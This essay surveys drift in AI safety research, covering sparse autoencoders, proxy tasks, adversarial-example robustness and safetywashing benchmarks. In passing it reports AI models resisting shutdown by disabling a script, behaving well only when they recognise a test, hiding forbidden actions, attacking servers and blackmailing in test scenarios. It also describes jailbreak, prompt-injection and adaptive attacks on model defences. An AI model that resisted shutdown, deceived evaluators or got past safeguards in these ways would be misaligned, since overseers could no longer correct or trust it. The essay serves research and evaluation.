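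In the steering test, a method had to make the model include the concept in its answers. An AI judge gave each answer separate scores from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. A zero on any of these made the overall score zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.9, compared with about 0.24 for difference-in-means and about 0.17 for SAEs.

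The SAEs performed poorly partly because the wrong features were chosen. Wu and colleagues had relied on automatic labels, and when they used labelled examples to help choose each feature, the detection score rose to about 0.91. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov later found that SAEs steered two to three times better after features with little effect on the model's output were discarded. That would put SAEs ahead of difference-in-means, though still well behind prompting. For some safety purposes, prompting is the wrong baseline, because a model trying to deceive people may not do what the prompt asks.

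DeepMind's negative results followed in March. Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including jailbreaks of kinds missing from the training data. They chose this test because they expected SAEs to do best on it. If features match real concepts, a detector built from a few of them should rely on harmful intent itself, while an ordinary detector might pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

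The ordinary detector, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation. It was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A detector built from a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. One built from about 20 features could, and it did well on new examples of the same kind, but it was clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE on chat data closed about half the gap. The team announced that it was making SAE research a lower priority, and guessed that the field as a whole had put too much effort into it.

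SAEBench, which Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and colleagues also released that month, examined the measures used to judge SAEs. They trained more than 200 SAEs of several designs and scored them on eight measures, including the usual curve, feature absorption, and how well an SAE could help remove one kind of knowledge from a model while leaving the rest. SAEs that did better on the curve did not reliably do better on the other measures. The Matryoshka SAE, which forces a small set of features to reconstruct the input reasonably well on their own before it adds finer ones, did slightly worse on the curve, so a team choosing designs by the curve alone would have rejected it. But it was much better at keeping concepts apart, and its advantage grew with the size of the SAE.

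### DeepMind's proxy tasks

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues at DeepMind wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping for an interpretable representation of any activation. In the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, they learned little about whether SAEs could provide one. They had lowered the error, but they could not say how low it needed to be or what a given error implied about what SAEs could do. They now think they would have made much faster progress if they had measured it on proxy tasks.

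A proxy task is a measurable task that stands in for a goal nobody can measure directly, which Nanda and colleagues call the "North Star". Under their rule for choosing a proxy task, researchers should imagine that they have succeeded at it and ask whether they would then believe they had come closer to the North Star. If they wouldn't, they need a different task. Detecting unfamiliar jailbreaks passes this test reasonably well, but lowering reconstruction error fails it.

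Their main example comes from Anthropic's usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the measured rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0 percent. The model had become better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this awareness. When they subtracted it while the model worked, the rate rose to about 8 percent.

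The goal was to learn how the model behaves when it doesn't think anyone is testing it, and steering gave the auditors a measurement they would not otherwise have had. Nanda and colleagues admit that the direction might have contained some misalignment, so that subtracting it caused the bad behaviour it seemed to reveal, though they don't think this happened. They also report that SAEs did no better than plain steering, although in 2024 they would have expected SAEs to make this sort of job easier.

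The team now recommends trying the simplest method first. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, so the researchers started by reading its written reasoning. The model seemed confused about whether to finish its mathematics problems or comply with the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown came first, it complied every time, and they ended the investigation there. The outside group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted under the same instruction, so the explanation may not hold for other models.

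Some of this looks like drift, since for a while the team's choices improved the curve more than they served its purpose. But only about 17 months passed between *Towards Monosemanticity* and the negative results, and the team ran the decisive test itself and published the result. "Most people pivot quietly," Hendrycks wrote in a comment thanking Nanda, but he added that the outcome had been "entirely foreseeable" and that the field should examine its habit of worshipping geniuses.

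The claim that proxy tasks would have saved much time is plausible but hard to check. Someone had to build good SAEs before anyone could test them fairly, and AxBench relied on a large collection of SAEs that DeepMind had released in 2024. A test on the crude SAEs of late 2023 might have produced the same negative result, but defenders could have blamed the quality of those SAEs.

### Anthropic's shorter horizon

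Anthropic's interpretability team, which had published *Towards Monosemanticity*, announced a similar change a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes the old agenda as a long-term effort to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now favours work that it expects to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

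Lindsey's reasons have more to do with the models than with disappointing tools. People have been able to monitor AI systems by reading their written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. The other reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it did so.

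Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult, but translating activations into text has gone better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these translations, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The team is continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise from their training.

An 18-month limit makes it much easier to find out whether a theory of impact was right. It also favours problems that Anthropic already has. The company would want to know why its model attacked someone's server even if it cared only about its customers, so some of this work may be work that others would have done anyway. The new schedule is poorly suited to a danger that first appears in three years, unless the basic science happens to cover it.

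### Ngo's objection

Ngo commented on the DeepMind post in December 2025, eight months before his essay on the alignment field's drift. He was sceptical of arguing from theories of change, comparative advantage and results within ten years. He wrote that people make important discoveries out of open-ended curiosity and can hardly ever say in advance how a discovery will change the world. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict this before they had invented their theories, while considering only plans that would work within ten years.

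He complained more broadly that a generation of safety researchers aims only at small reductions in risk and has forgotten that anyone could aim to understand intelligence. After a reader objected, he clarified that he mostly meant other parts of the field, which he said were less principled than pragmatic interpretability.

Ngo is one of the severest critics of drift, but here he objects to impact scrutiny itself. The two positions are compatible because he believes researchers can nearly always find a scenario that favours their own project. If so, asking them for a theory of impact may just produce better excuses.

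One reader answered Ngo that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. Wei Dai pointed out that curiosity also drove much of the AI progress that created the danger, and worried that curious researchers could do harm by solving the wrong problems first. Ngo replied that early AI researchers had been trying to understand cognition, and that the field put this aside when deep learning offered clearer metrics. He conceded that it is easy to make such a theory fit the past.

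Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs. They disagree among themselves about how much of it the field needs, but think researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it. As a compromise, they propose that researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task on which the insight makes a difference. Researchers may continue after that, but they should "consciously decide to, rather than drifting". Two weeks is very short for research like Darwin's, but it is long enough to notice that a project consists of lowering an error that nobody knows how to interpret.

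The race to lower error along the trade-off curve fits neither side's account well. The researchers had not worked out what a lower error would do for safety, and lowering it taught them little about how models think. Ngo's remark about deep learning describes this fairly well, because people had again set aside a hard question to improve a number.

The best recent evidence for curiosity-driven research is Cammarata's essay, which appeared by October 2026. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find one of the original examples of superposition in 2019. After many months of looking directly at neurons, he now believes that he and his colleagues misread that example, and that most neurons were understandable all along. Flaws in the old image model's architecture made its last layer look jumbled. With ordinary architectural improvements and no change in size or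 training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

He tentatively estimates that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI could explain only about 1.7 percent of neurons by its most generous measure. He warns that the figures depend on how much counts as one job. For example, he describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". He treats this as one job that grew offshoots, but someone stricter would count several jobs.

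If Cammarata is right, the reason for building SAEs was partly mistaken, and neither the curve nor most proxy tasks would have exposed the mistake. AxBench can show that SAEs are worse than a simple method, but not that the neurons were never tangled. Cammarata calls his claim a working hypothesis, and other researchers have had little time to test it. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in this work.

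### Proxy tasks as the next streetlight

A proxy task is also a measurable problem, so researchers could end up pursuing it for its own sake, as they did with the curve. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review on LessWrong, endorses DeepMind's change of course but warns that the harder people optimise a proxy, the more likely it is to diverge from the goal it stands for. Nanda and colleagues also raise this problem, known as Goodhart's law. They imagine a lie detector that catches a lie only when the model's reasoning openly admits it, for example by stating a plan to lie. If 95 of the 100 lies in a benchmark are like this, the detector can score 95 percent while missing every case of careful deception. Later teams would then compete over the remaining five points, or add more open admissions to the benchmark.

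Their remedy is to keep asking how the task could differ from the goal, to test on different data, and to replace the task when it stops being informative. They also hold work on toy models and very small language models to a higher standard, which would have ruled out much of the early circuit research, including most work on indirect objects in GPT-2 Small. All this depends on researchers being willing to give up a task they are doing well on. Publication, hiring, and benchmarks that mostly track general capability do little to reward this.

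According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful during the research, and he is wary of focusing on them too much. His team starts from a strange behaviour and tries whatever seems promising until someone understands it. Researchers who choose a task after the discovery are less able to overfit to it, but they can more easily pick one that favours their result, so readers have to judge whether the task is demanding.

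*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that research cannot pursue both understanding and measurable success, because the metric always displaces the understanding. Its example is a method from Anthropic that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in May in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a written description, another turns the description back into an activation, and the two are trained together so that the reconstructed activation matches the original. The post objects that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to which words, and that the first copy may invent thoughts the original model never had.

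This is a real weakness in a monitor. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues knew that their training did not directly reward faithful descriptions, and they checked important findings by other methods. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, their tool pointed to cases in which the model believed it was being tested and did not say so. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than those without it.

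The method is also useful to compare with SAEs because both are trained to reconstruct activations. Reconstruction error was a good training objective for SAEs, but problems arose when researchers also used it to judge whether the research was succeeding. The researchers who developed this method kept the objective but judged the result by something else.

The fear that metrics will crowd out understanding was premature in 2025. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers were taking the pragmatic approach, compared with 100 to 200 in reverse engineering. Anthropic's move has since shifted the balance somewhat.

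### Looking for the unexpected

The negative results mostly concern tasks where people already know what they want to find. If someone can collect 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones, a linear probe will find the difference, and an SAE adds little. But an SAE needs no labels, so it can suggest differences that nobody had thought to look for, and Nanda and colleagues still recommend it for this. They credit SAEs and a closely related method with showing that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, that models sometimes plan ahead, and that one model had a hidden goal its trainers had planted.

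In a companion post, Google DeepMind's team gives examples in which SAEs helped people study large sets of text. Jiang and colleagues ran the replies of several leading chatbots through open models and applied SAEs to the activations. They found that Grok-4 was unusually cautious, and they didn't need access to its internals or a prior suspicion of caution to find this.

Anthropic has kept using SAEs too. Its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) called them a valuable tool for characterising safety-relevant behaviour, but said that a short conversation can produce thousands or even millions of feature activations, many of them about punctuation or grammar. Researchers in the company's fellows programme tried averaging the model's activations over a whole turn of conversation and training an SAE on the averages. In one conversation, a chatbot wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without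 a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the new SAE's strongest feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

The fellows then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the two SAEs. Given a list of features, it picked the right turn out of ten 95 percent of the time with the ordinary SAE and 74 percent with the new one. But when it judged which list described the whole turn better, it preferred the new SAE's list 77 percent of the time. Someone who cared only about the first result would have dropped the idea, but an auditor trying to learn what went wrong would probably care more about the second. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like remarks at a lab meeting.

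A plausible description can still be false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the field to brain imaging. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" related to social emotions because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. SAEs can likewise give convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test every explanation against explicit alternatives and state how uncertain it is.

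The hidden-goal experiment has a similar weakness. Nanda and colleagues point out that the investigators had access to training data containing a small share of obviously suspicious documents. Some of the winning teams had in effect used a sophisticated search engine, and real deception may leave no such documents.

Researchers can check some findings by changing a feature and observing the effect. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an experiment with 129 two-choice questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku normally answered perfectly. When the user added a remark suggesting a harmful purpose, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, about chance. Using a relative of the SAE, the team found a feature connected with refusal that seemed to keep the model from attending to the correct answer. Suppressing that feature alone raised accuracy to 93 percent. Méloux and colleagues warn that even causal tests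 can produce convincing explanations of random networks, but a random network could not have answered these questions correctly.

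## Adversarial examples and the small-perturbation benchmark

The race to lower the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders lasted about a year and a half. Researchers have worked on another easily measured problem, robustness to adversarial examples, for more than a decade. An adversarial example is an input an attacker designs to make a machine learning model fail. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues took images that a classifier labelled correctly and made it mislabel them by changing the pixels too slightly for people to notice.

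### The standard problem

Most research on this weakness uses one formal version of it. CIFAR-10, the usual test set, consists of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers, which researchers scale to lie between 0 and 1. The attacker may add a change δ to the image x as long as no single number moves by more than ε:

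**max |δᵢ| ≤ ε, usually with ε = 8/255**

This way of measuring size by the largest single change is called the ℓ∞ norm. Computers store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attacker may shift each one by at most 8 steps, about 3 percent of the range. If f is the classifier and y is the right label, then

**worst-case error = share of test images for which some permitted δ makes f(x + δ) ≠ y**

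Robust accuracy is 100 percent minus this error.

A toy classifier shows how such small changes can add up. Suppose it multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers by either 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and chooses a label based on whether the total is positive. An attacker who knows these weights can change every number in the direction that pushes the total toward the wrong label, which moves it by about 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.02. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy proposed an explanation along these lines in 2014.

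Finding the worst permitted change to an image is generally intractable for real networks. Researchers instead run an attack, a program that searches for a harmful change, and count the images the model still labels correctly. This gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, so a weak attack makes a poor defence look good. The most successful defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model throughout training and teach it to label the altered images correctly.

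### Thousands of papers

The problem is well suited to academic research. Teams that disagree on other questions can agree on whether a defence worked, and the images are small enough for a university group to run experiments cheaply. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) added a public ranking with fixed rules. It tested every entry with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier attacks failed to make the model misclassify. It excluded some types of model, such as those that behave randomly, because their design often makes attacks harder to run without making the model more robust.

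The security researcher Nicholas Carlini kept a list of papers on adversarial examples. It had more than 1,000 entries, according to a reading guide he last updated in November 2019 (Carlini, 2018). By 2021 it had passed 3,000, and it had 13,697 when updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A group at Waseda has continued the list with an automatic classifier, which had added 2,806 papers by September 2026. Many of these papers concern malware, robots or chatbots, so the totals overstate the work on small changes to images.

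Here are some leading results on the CIFAR-10 ranking at ε = 8/255, as RobustBench lists them:

| Year | Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | No defence | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| 2018 | Adversarial training | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | The same, with extra unlabelled images | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | A larger network and extra images | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.3% | 71.1% |
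| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.7% | 73.7% |

This is progress, but it has slowed and become expensive. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* notes that the best models are often very large and come from industry labs. The ranking also includes two defences from leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 whose robust accuracy turned out to be below 0.3 percent.

A perfect score may not be possible. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the paper behind the top entry, reports that people score only about 90 percent on the attacked images, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer match their labels. So the standard budget sometimes changes what a picture shows, though it was supposed to be too small to do so.

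### Who would attack this way?

Many of the papers described their work as a contribution to security. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, checked whether it was. They found well over fifty papers that used essentially the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. They then examined the real attackers whom these papers mentioned:

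| Attacker | An easier or more effective option |
|---|---|
| Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign | Cover the sign or knock it over |
| A malware author | Rewrite the program in any way that keeps it working |
| Someone impersonating an authorised person at a checkpoint | Wear a disguise that also fools the guards |
| A driver avoiding traffic cameras | Obscure the number plate |
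| A cheque forger | Forge the cheque in the traditional way |

Gilmer and colleagues classified attackers by what they are free to do and looked for real cases of each kind. A pirate streaming a boxing match must keep the fight watchable but can crop the picture, because the viewers also want the stream to evade detection. A spammer has to deliver an advertisement but can design the image from scratch. Someone unlocking a stolen phone can show it anything. None of these attackers has to keep the change tiny. Gilmer and colleagues were "unable to find a compelling example" of an attacker whose changes must be undetectable.

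They also pointed out that an attacker can submit unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Defences that lower accuracy on such images make this easier. In the figures above, the undefended model gets 5.2 percent of unaltered images wrong and the 2018 defence 12.9 percent, so this attacker would succeed about two and a half times as often against the defended model. The accuracy gap has since nearly closed on CIFAR-10, but *VanillaBench* (2026) finds it is still substantial on harder sets of images.

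In a small experiment, Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence for images of handwritten digits, which nobody had broken under the standard rules, by altering only the background of the images. People could still read every digit, but the model's accuracy fell to zero.

They proposed different rules for papers that claim to improve security:

- Name at least one real system, and base the attacker's goals and abilities on it.
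- Explain where the attacker's starting image comes from, if there is one.
- Justify any loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs.
- Test the defence on kinds of change that the developers did not train it on.

Researchers who were unable to do this could still study small changes for another reason, such as understanding how networks generalise, but they should state that reason.

Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with parts of the paper. He argued that accuracy on ordinary test images is also a poor guide to security, because an attacker cares how easily and reliably errors can be found, not how many there are. He suggested choosing a defence by how often attacks are likely to occur. If a defence lowers ordinary accuracy by *a* points and raises robust accuracy by *r* points, it reduces total errors when attacks make up more than a/(a + r) of all inputs. This threshold is about 15 percent for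 the 2018 defence in the table and about 1.5 percent for the 2024 one. This method is sensible, but the calculation holds only if attackers obey the standard rules, which his co-authors doubted.

Practitioners seem to have shared the doubt. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations had heard of adversarial examples but said the subject "looks futuristic".

### What carried over to language models

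Language models gave researchers the realistic attackers that Gilmer and colleagues had asked for. People try to jailbreak chatbots, and they plant instructions in emails or web pages for AI agents to read (prompt injection), and in both cases they can write whatever they like.

The result has been disappointing so far. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), including Carlini, first titled their position paper *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* and later renamed it *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They observe that even the toy problem is largely unsolved after a decade, and that the problems that replaced it are worse in three ways.

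Adversarial problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models than for image classifiers. Whether an answer is "harmful" is a matter of judgement, unlike whether a label is wrong, and the attacker's text has no natural limit equivalent to ε. A program can adjust pixels smoothly toward a mistake, but text changes in jumps, and human experts still find better attacks than programs do. Defenders therefore can't generate the worst cases automatically and train against them, as they do in adversarial training on images. To evaluate results, researchers often ask another AI model whether an answer was harmful, but these judges make mistakes and can be fooled. Companies also change their models without notice, so nobody can repeat the test.

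Rando and colleagues consider the objection that problems look harder only because researchers have finally started working on real ones. They also accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they see little improvement in the worst case, which is what matters against a determined attacker.

They recommend small, formal problems for anyone who wants scientific understanding, which appears to contradict the advice of Gilmer and colleagues. But they also accept research on badly defined problems when the danger is clear and immediate. Like Gilmer and colleagues, they mainly want each paper to state which purpose it serves so that readers can judge it accordingly, which is close to asking for a theory of impact.

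### The case for the toy problem

Adversarial examples are a simple problem that a decade of work has not solved, and they showed that a model can be more accurate than people on ordinary images and still fail on images that people find easy. Carlini and others argued in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that robustness therefore measures a kind of progress "orthogonal to performance". The undefended model in the table has the highest accuracy on ordinary images and no robustness, so a team cannot improve its rank merely by building a more capable model, as it can on some other safety benchmarks.

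The failure also affected what companies expect from their defences. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) links the vulnerability of Google's models to the one described in early work on adversarial examples, and cites that literature for the view that training alone cannot fully remove it. The paper recommends several layers of defence around the model.

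The field's most useful product was probably the adaptive attack, a method of testing a defence by studying it and designing an attack specifically for it. By 2018 Carlini, David Wagner and Anish Athalye had used this method to show that 18 published defences were weaker than their inventors had reported. The inventors had typically tested them against standard attacks.

Google adversarially trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of prompt injection and saw no noticeable loss of general ability. A fixed set of attacks that had worked 92 percent of the time on Gemini 2.0 worked only 18 percent of the time on the new model. When Shi and colleagues let the attacks adapt to Gemini 2.5, the best of them succeeded 94.6 percent of the time in one scenario. Adding a warning to the model's instructions reduced this to 6.2 percent. The researchers write that without the adaptive tests, they would have overestimated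 the model's robustness.

Anthropic's safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are more relevant to catastrophic risk. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which screened users' questions and the model's answers separately. Further testing exposed answers that looked harmless unless read with the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues responded with classifiers that read both together, and with linear probes on the model's activations, the same simple tool that had outperformed sparse autoencoders. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system, and none found a single method that produced answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. The system flagged 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38 percent for the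 first version. These results don't guarantee security, since experts working outside the bounty programme broke an intermediate version, though this took much effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues cite the 2019 guide on the point that attackers adapt, though a citation is weak evidence of influence. The defence draws little on small-perturbation research. Security experts had assumed since the nineteenth century that an attacker knows how the defence works, so Anthropic and Google might well have tested this way regardless.

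The lesson also spread less widely than defenders of the field might hope. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 recent defences for language models, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. Many researchers now test a defence against a fixed list of old attacks. Others run automated attacks, but usually take generic ones from earlier work without adapting them to the defence. Nasr and colleagues consider current practice worse in this respect than it was a decade ago. Some researchers did bring the right habits to language models. Nasr and colleagues include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and some of them had spent years breaking defences for image classifiers.

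### Drift toward irrelevance

This work drifted little toward capabilities, since most of these defences made models slightly worse at their ordinary task. In the formula V = S − kC, C is about zero or negative, and the main loss was researchers' time.

According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the small-perturbation problem as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. By 2018 Goodfellow had co-authored a paper reporting that the best solutions amounted to training on the metric and did not seem to carry over. Researchers went on improving their scores on the metric. Croce and colleagues acknowledged that robustness to small changes is "necessary but not sufficient", and suggested other uses for it, such as making networks easier to interpret. But many defence papers had claimed to improve security,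 and nobody decided to give up that aim. The work therefore fits the definition of drift, in this case toward irrelevance.

Prestige probably helped to keep the work going. Most entries on the ranking come from leading conferences, whose reviewers accepted some defences that gave almost no protection. The conferences rewarded this work, but that doesn't show what the researchers wanted. Many worked on machine learning generally and had never claimed to be reducing catastrophic risk, so they cannot have drifted away from that goal.

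The work on evaluation did not drift. The researchers set out to learn whether defences worked, found that most did not, and then asked the same question about language models. But they had broken the 18 defences and published their guide by early 2019, and Carlini's list still had only a little over 1,000 papers that November. The discovery that defences need adaptive tests therefore cannot justify the 12,000 or so papers added by 2025.

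## Safety benchmarks that measure or reward general capability

Many safety benchmarks, unlike the RobustBench ranking, reward a model for being more capable. If a chatbot does better on a truthfulness test only because it knows more facts, its developer can present an ordinary gain in capability as a gain in safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, and in a 2024 study they measured how many popular benchmarks allow it.

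Researchers deliberately build other tests to measure capability, to learn when a model becomes able to do something dangerous. The worry is that developers will treat high scores on these tests as a goal instead of a warning. The best-documented cases are SWE-bench Verified, a programming test from OpenAI, and FrontierMath, a mathematics test from the research group Epoch AI.

### From test scores to a correlation

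The method of Ren and colleagues has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of many models on standard capability tests. For each test, subtract the average score and divide by the standard deviation, so that tests with different scales count equally.
2. Combine these standardised scores into one number per model. Principal component analysis supplies the weights by finding the weighted sum on which the models differ most. This sum, the first principal component, is the capability score.
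3. Rank the models by capability score and again by a safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer. The Spearman correlation, ρ, measures how well the two rankings agree, from 1 (identical) to −1 (reversed).

Here are five made-up models:

| Model | Knowledge test | Maths test | Capability score | Truthfulness quiz | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | −1.0 | 45 | 80 |
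| B | 40 | 10 | −1.5 | 35 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 20 | −0.5 | 40 | 70 |
| D | 60 | 40 | 1.0 | 60 | 40 |
| E | 70 | 50 | 2.0 | 70 | 60 |

The knowledge scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 14.1, so model E is 1.41 standard deviations above average. It is equally far above average in maths. With only two tests that broadly agree, both get the same weight, 0.71, and E's capability score is 0.71 × 1.41 + 0.71 × 1.41 = 2.0. The capability score captures 85 percent of the variation in the two tests. The correlation is then

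**ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n³ − n)**

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. On the truthfulness quiz, A and C have swapped places and the other ranks match, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 0.9. For jailbreak resistance, Σd² = 24 and ρ = −0.2. In this example a developer could expect a better quiz score from any more capable model, but not better resistance to jailbreaks.

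The first component explained 71 percent of the variation across the study's 26 chat models and 12 capability tests. It explained 78 percent when Ren and colleagues repeated the analysis on 27 base models, which have had no training as chatbots. They also correlated the safety scores with the computing power used in training, where they could estimate it, and got similar results.

### Which benchmarks track capability

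Two capability tests in the study correlated with each other at 68 percent on average. A safety benchmark with a similar figure is therefore about as close to general capability as another capability test would be. Ren and colleagues count anything below 40 percent as low. These are their main results for chat models:

| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench | 79% |
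| Human preferences | Chatbot Arena | 62% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA | 78% |
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY | 89% |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82% |
| Bias | BBQ (ambiguous), CrowS-Pairs, Discrim-Eval | −37%, 29%, 33% |
| Calibration | Brier score | 96% |
| Calibration | RMS calibration error | 20% |
| Older adversarial text tests | ANLI, AdvGLUE | 82%, 66% |
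| Jailbreak resistance | Three kinds of attack | −28% to −43% |
| Avoiding flattery | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Avoiding power-seeking | MACHIAVELLI | −46% |
| Lacking hazardous knowledge | WMDP | −81% to −88% |

(The calibration figures are correlations with accuracy on one test, not with the capability score.)

Around half of the benchmarks were highly correlated with capability. More capable models were better at recognising moral considerations in everyday situations, which the ETHICS benchmark tests, but they also sought more power in the text adventure games used by MACHIAVELLI. Dan Hendrycks, the study's last author, had helped create both benchmarks, so he was criticising some of his own work.

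Calibration shows that the choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of topic. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 percent of the time when it claims to be 70 percent sure. For a model that always states the same confidence, the Brier score is

**Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)**

and lower is better. Suppose one model is right 60 percent of the time and says so. Its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Another is right 90 percent of the time but claims to be 99 percent sure, and its score is 0.008 + 0.09 = 0.098. The overconfident model wins easily because it knows more. RMS calibration error uses only the first term, so it picks the honest one.

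The Brier score works well for comparing two calibration methods on the same model, but Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers would stick to an agreement to use a metric only where it works well. The bias benchmark BBQ, for example, includes a version with unambiguous questions as a comparison. That version mostly tests reading comprehension, but Google DeepMind has reported results on it as a safety metric.

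### Objections to the method

A correlation across existing models partly reflects how those models were developed. Newer models tend to be more capable and have usually had more safety training, so capability and safety could rise together even if capability does nothing for safety. If every developer began to remove knowledge of weapons from its best models, WMDP's correlation could turn positive without any change to the test. Ren and colleagues accept that people will have to recalculate the correlations as training methods change.

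The results for base models weaken this objection, because nobody had trained those models to be truthful or agreeable assistants. Among them, capability still correlated at 70 percent with TruthfulQA scores and at −66 percent with resistance to flattery, so chatbot training can't be the main cause of either correlation.

The sample is also less varied than it looks. Eight of the 26 chat models are different sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5, and models from one family share training data and methods. Correlations of 80 percent are probably reliable, but there are too few independent models to put much weight on the difference between 33 percent, which counts as low, and 46 percent, which doesn't.

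Other critics question whether one number can represent capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also places models on a single scale and finds that this scale predicts most benchmark results well. But it cites a separate analysis that found a second component, nicknamed "Claudiness", associated with models that are good at coding and poor at vision and maths. A safety benchmark built around coding agents might track this second component and look unrelated to capability on the first. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) objects that principal component analysis only summarises the data, whereas a latent factor model can be tested against the data.

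The most important objection is that a property can improve with capability and still matter for safety. A false answer about a drug dose does the same harm whether the cause is ignorance or dishonesty. Ren and colleagues don't deny this. They argue that if larger models will be more truthful anyway, an additional safety researcher would add little by working on truthfulness and should instead work on problems that persist or get worse with scale.

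This is good advice on average, but it assumes that scale will improve the property enough and in time, which a correlation can't show. In the toy example, the best model still gets 30 percent of the truthfulness quiz wrong. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is useful either, as Ren and colleagues point out. A benchmark that scored models by coin toss would have a correlation of about zero.

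### Newer tests of the same idea

None of the main later studies repeats the analysis on the same benchmarks, but two from 2026 examine closely related questions. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied four safety benchmarks for AI agents, using two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, to measure capability. Across 20 models, those with higher knowledge scores tended to do better at ordinary customer-service tasks (ρ = 0.60). Across 21 models, those with higher scores tended to behave worse in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak secrets (ρ = −0.44). Expanding the second group to 40 models weakened the correlation to −0.16, but the data were too noisy to show that the relationship had really changed.

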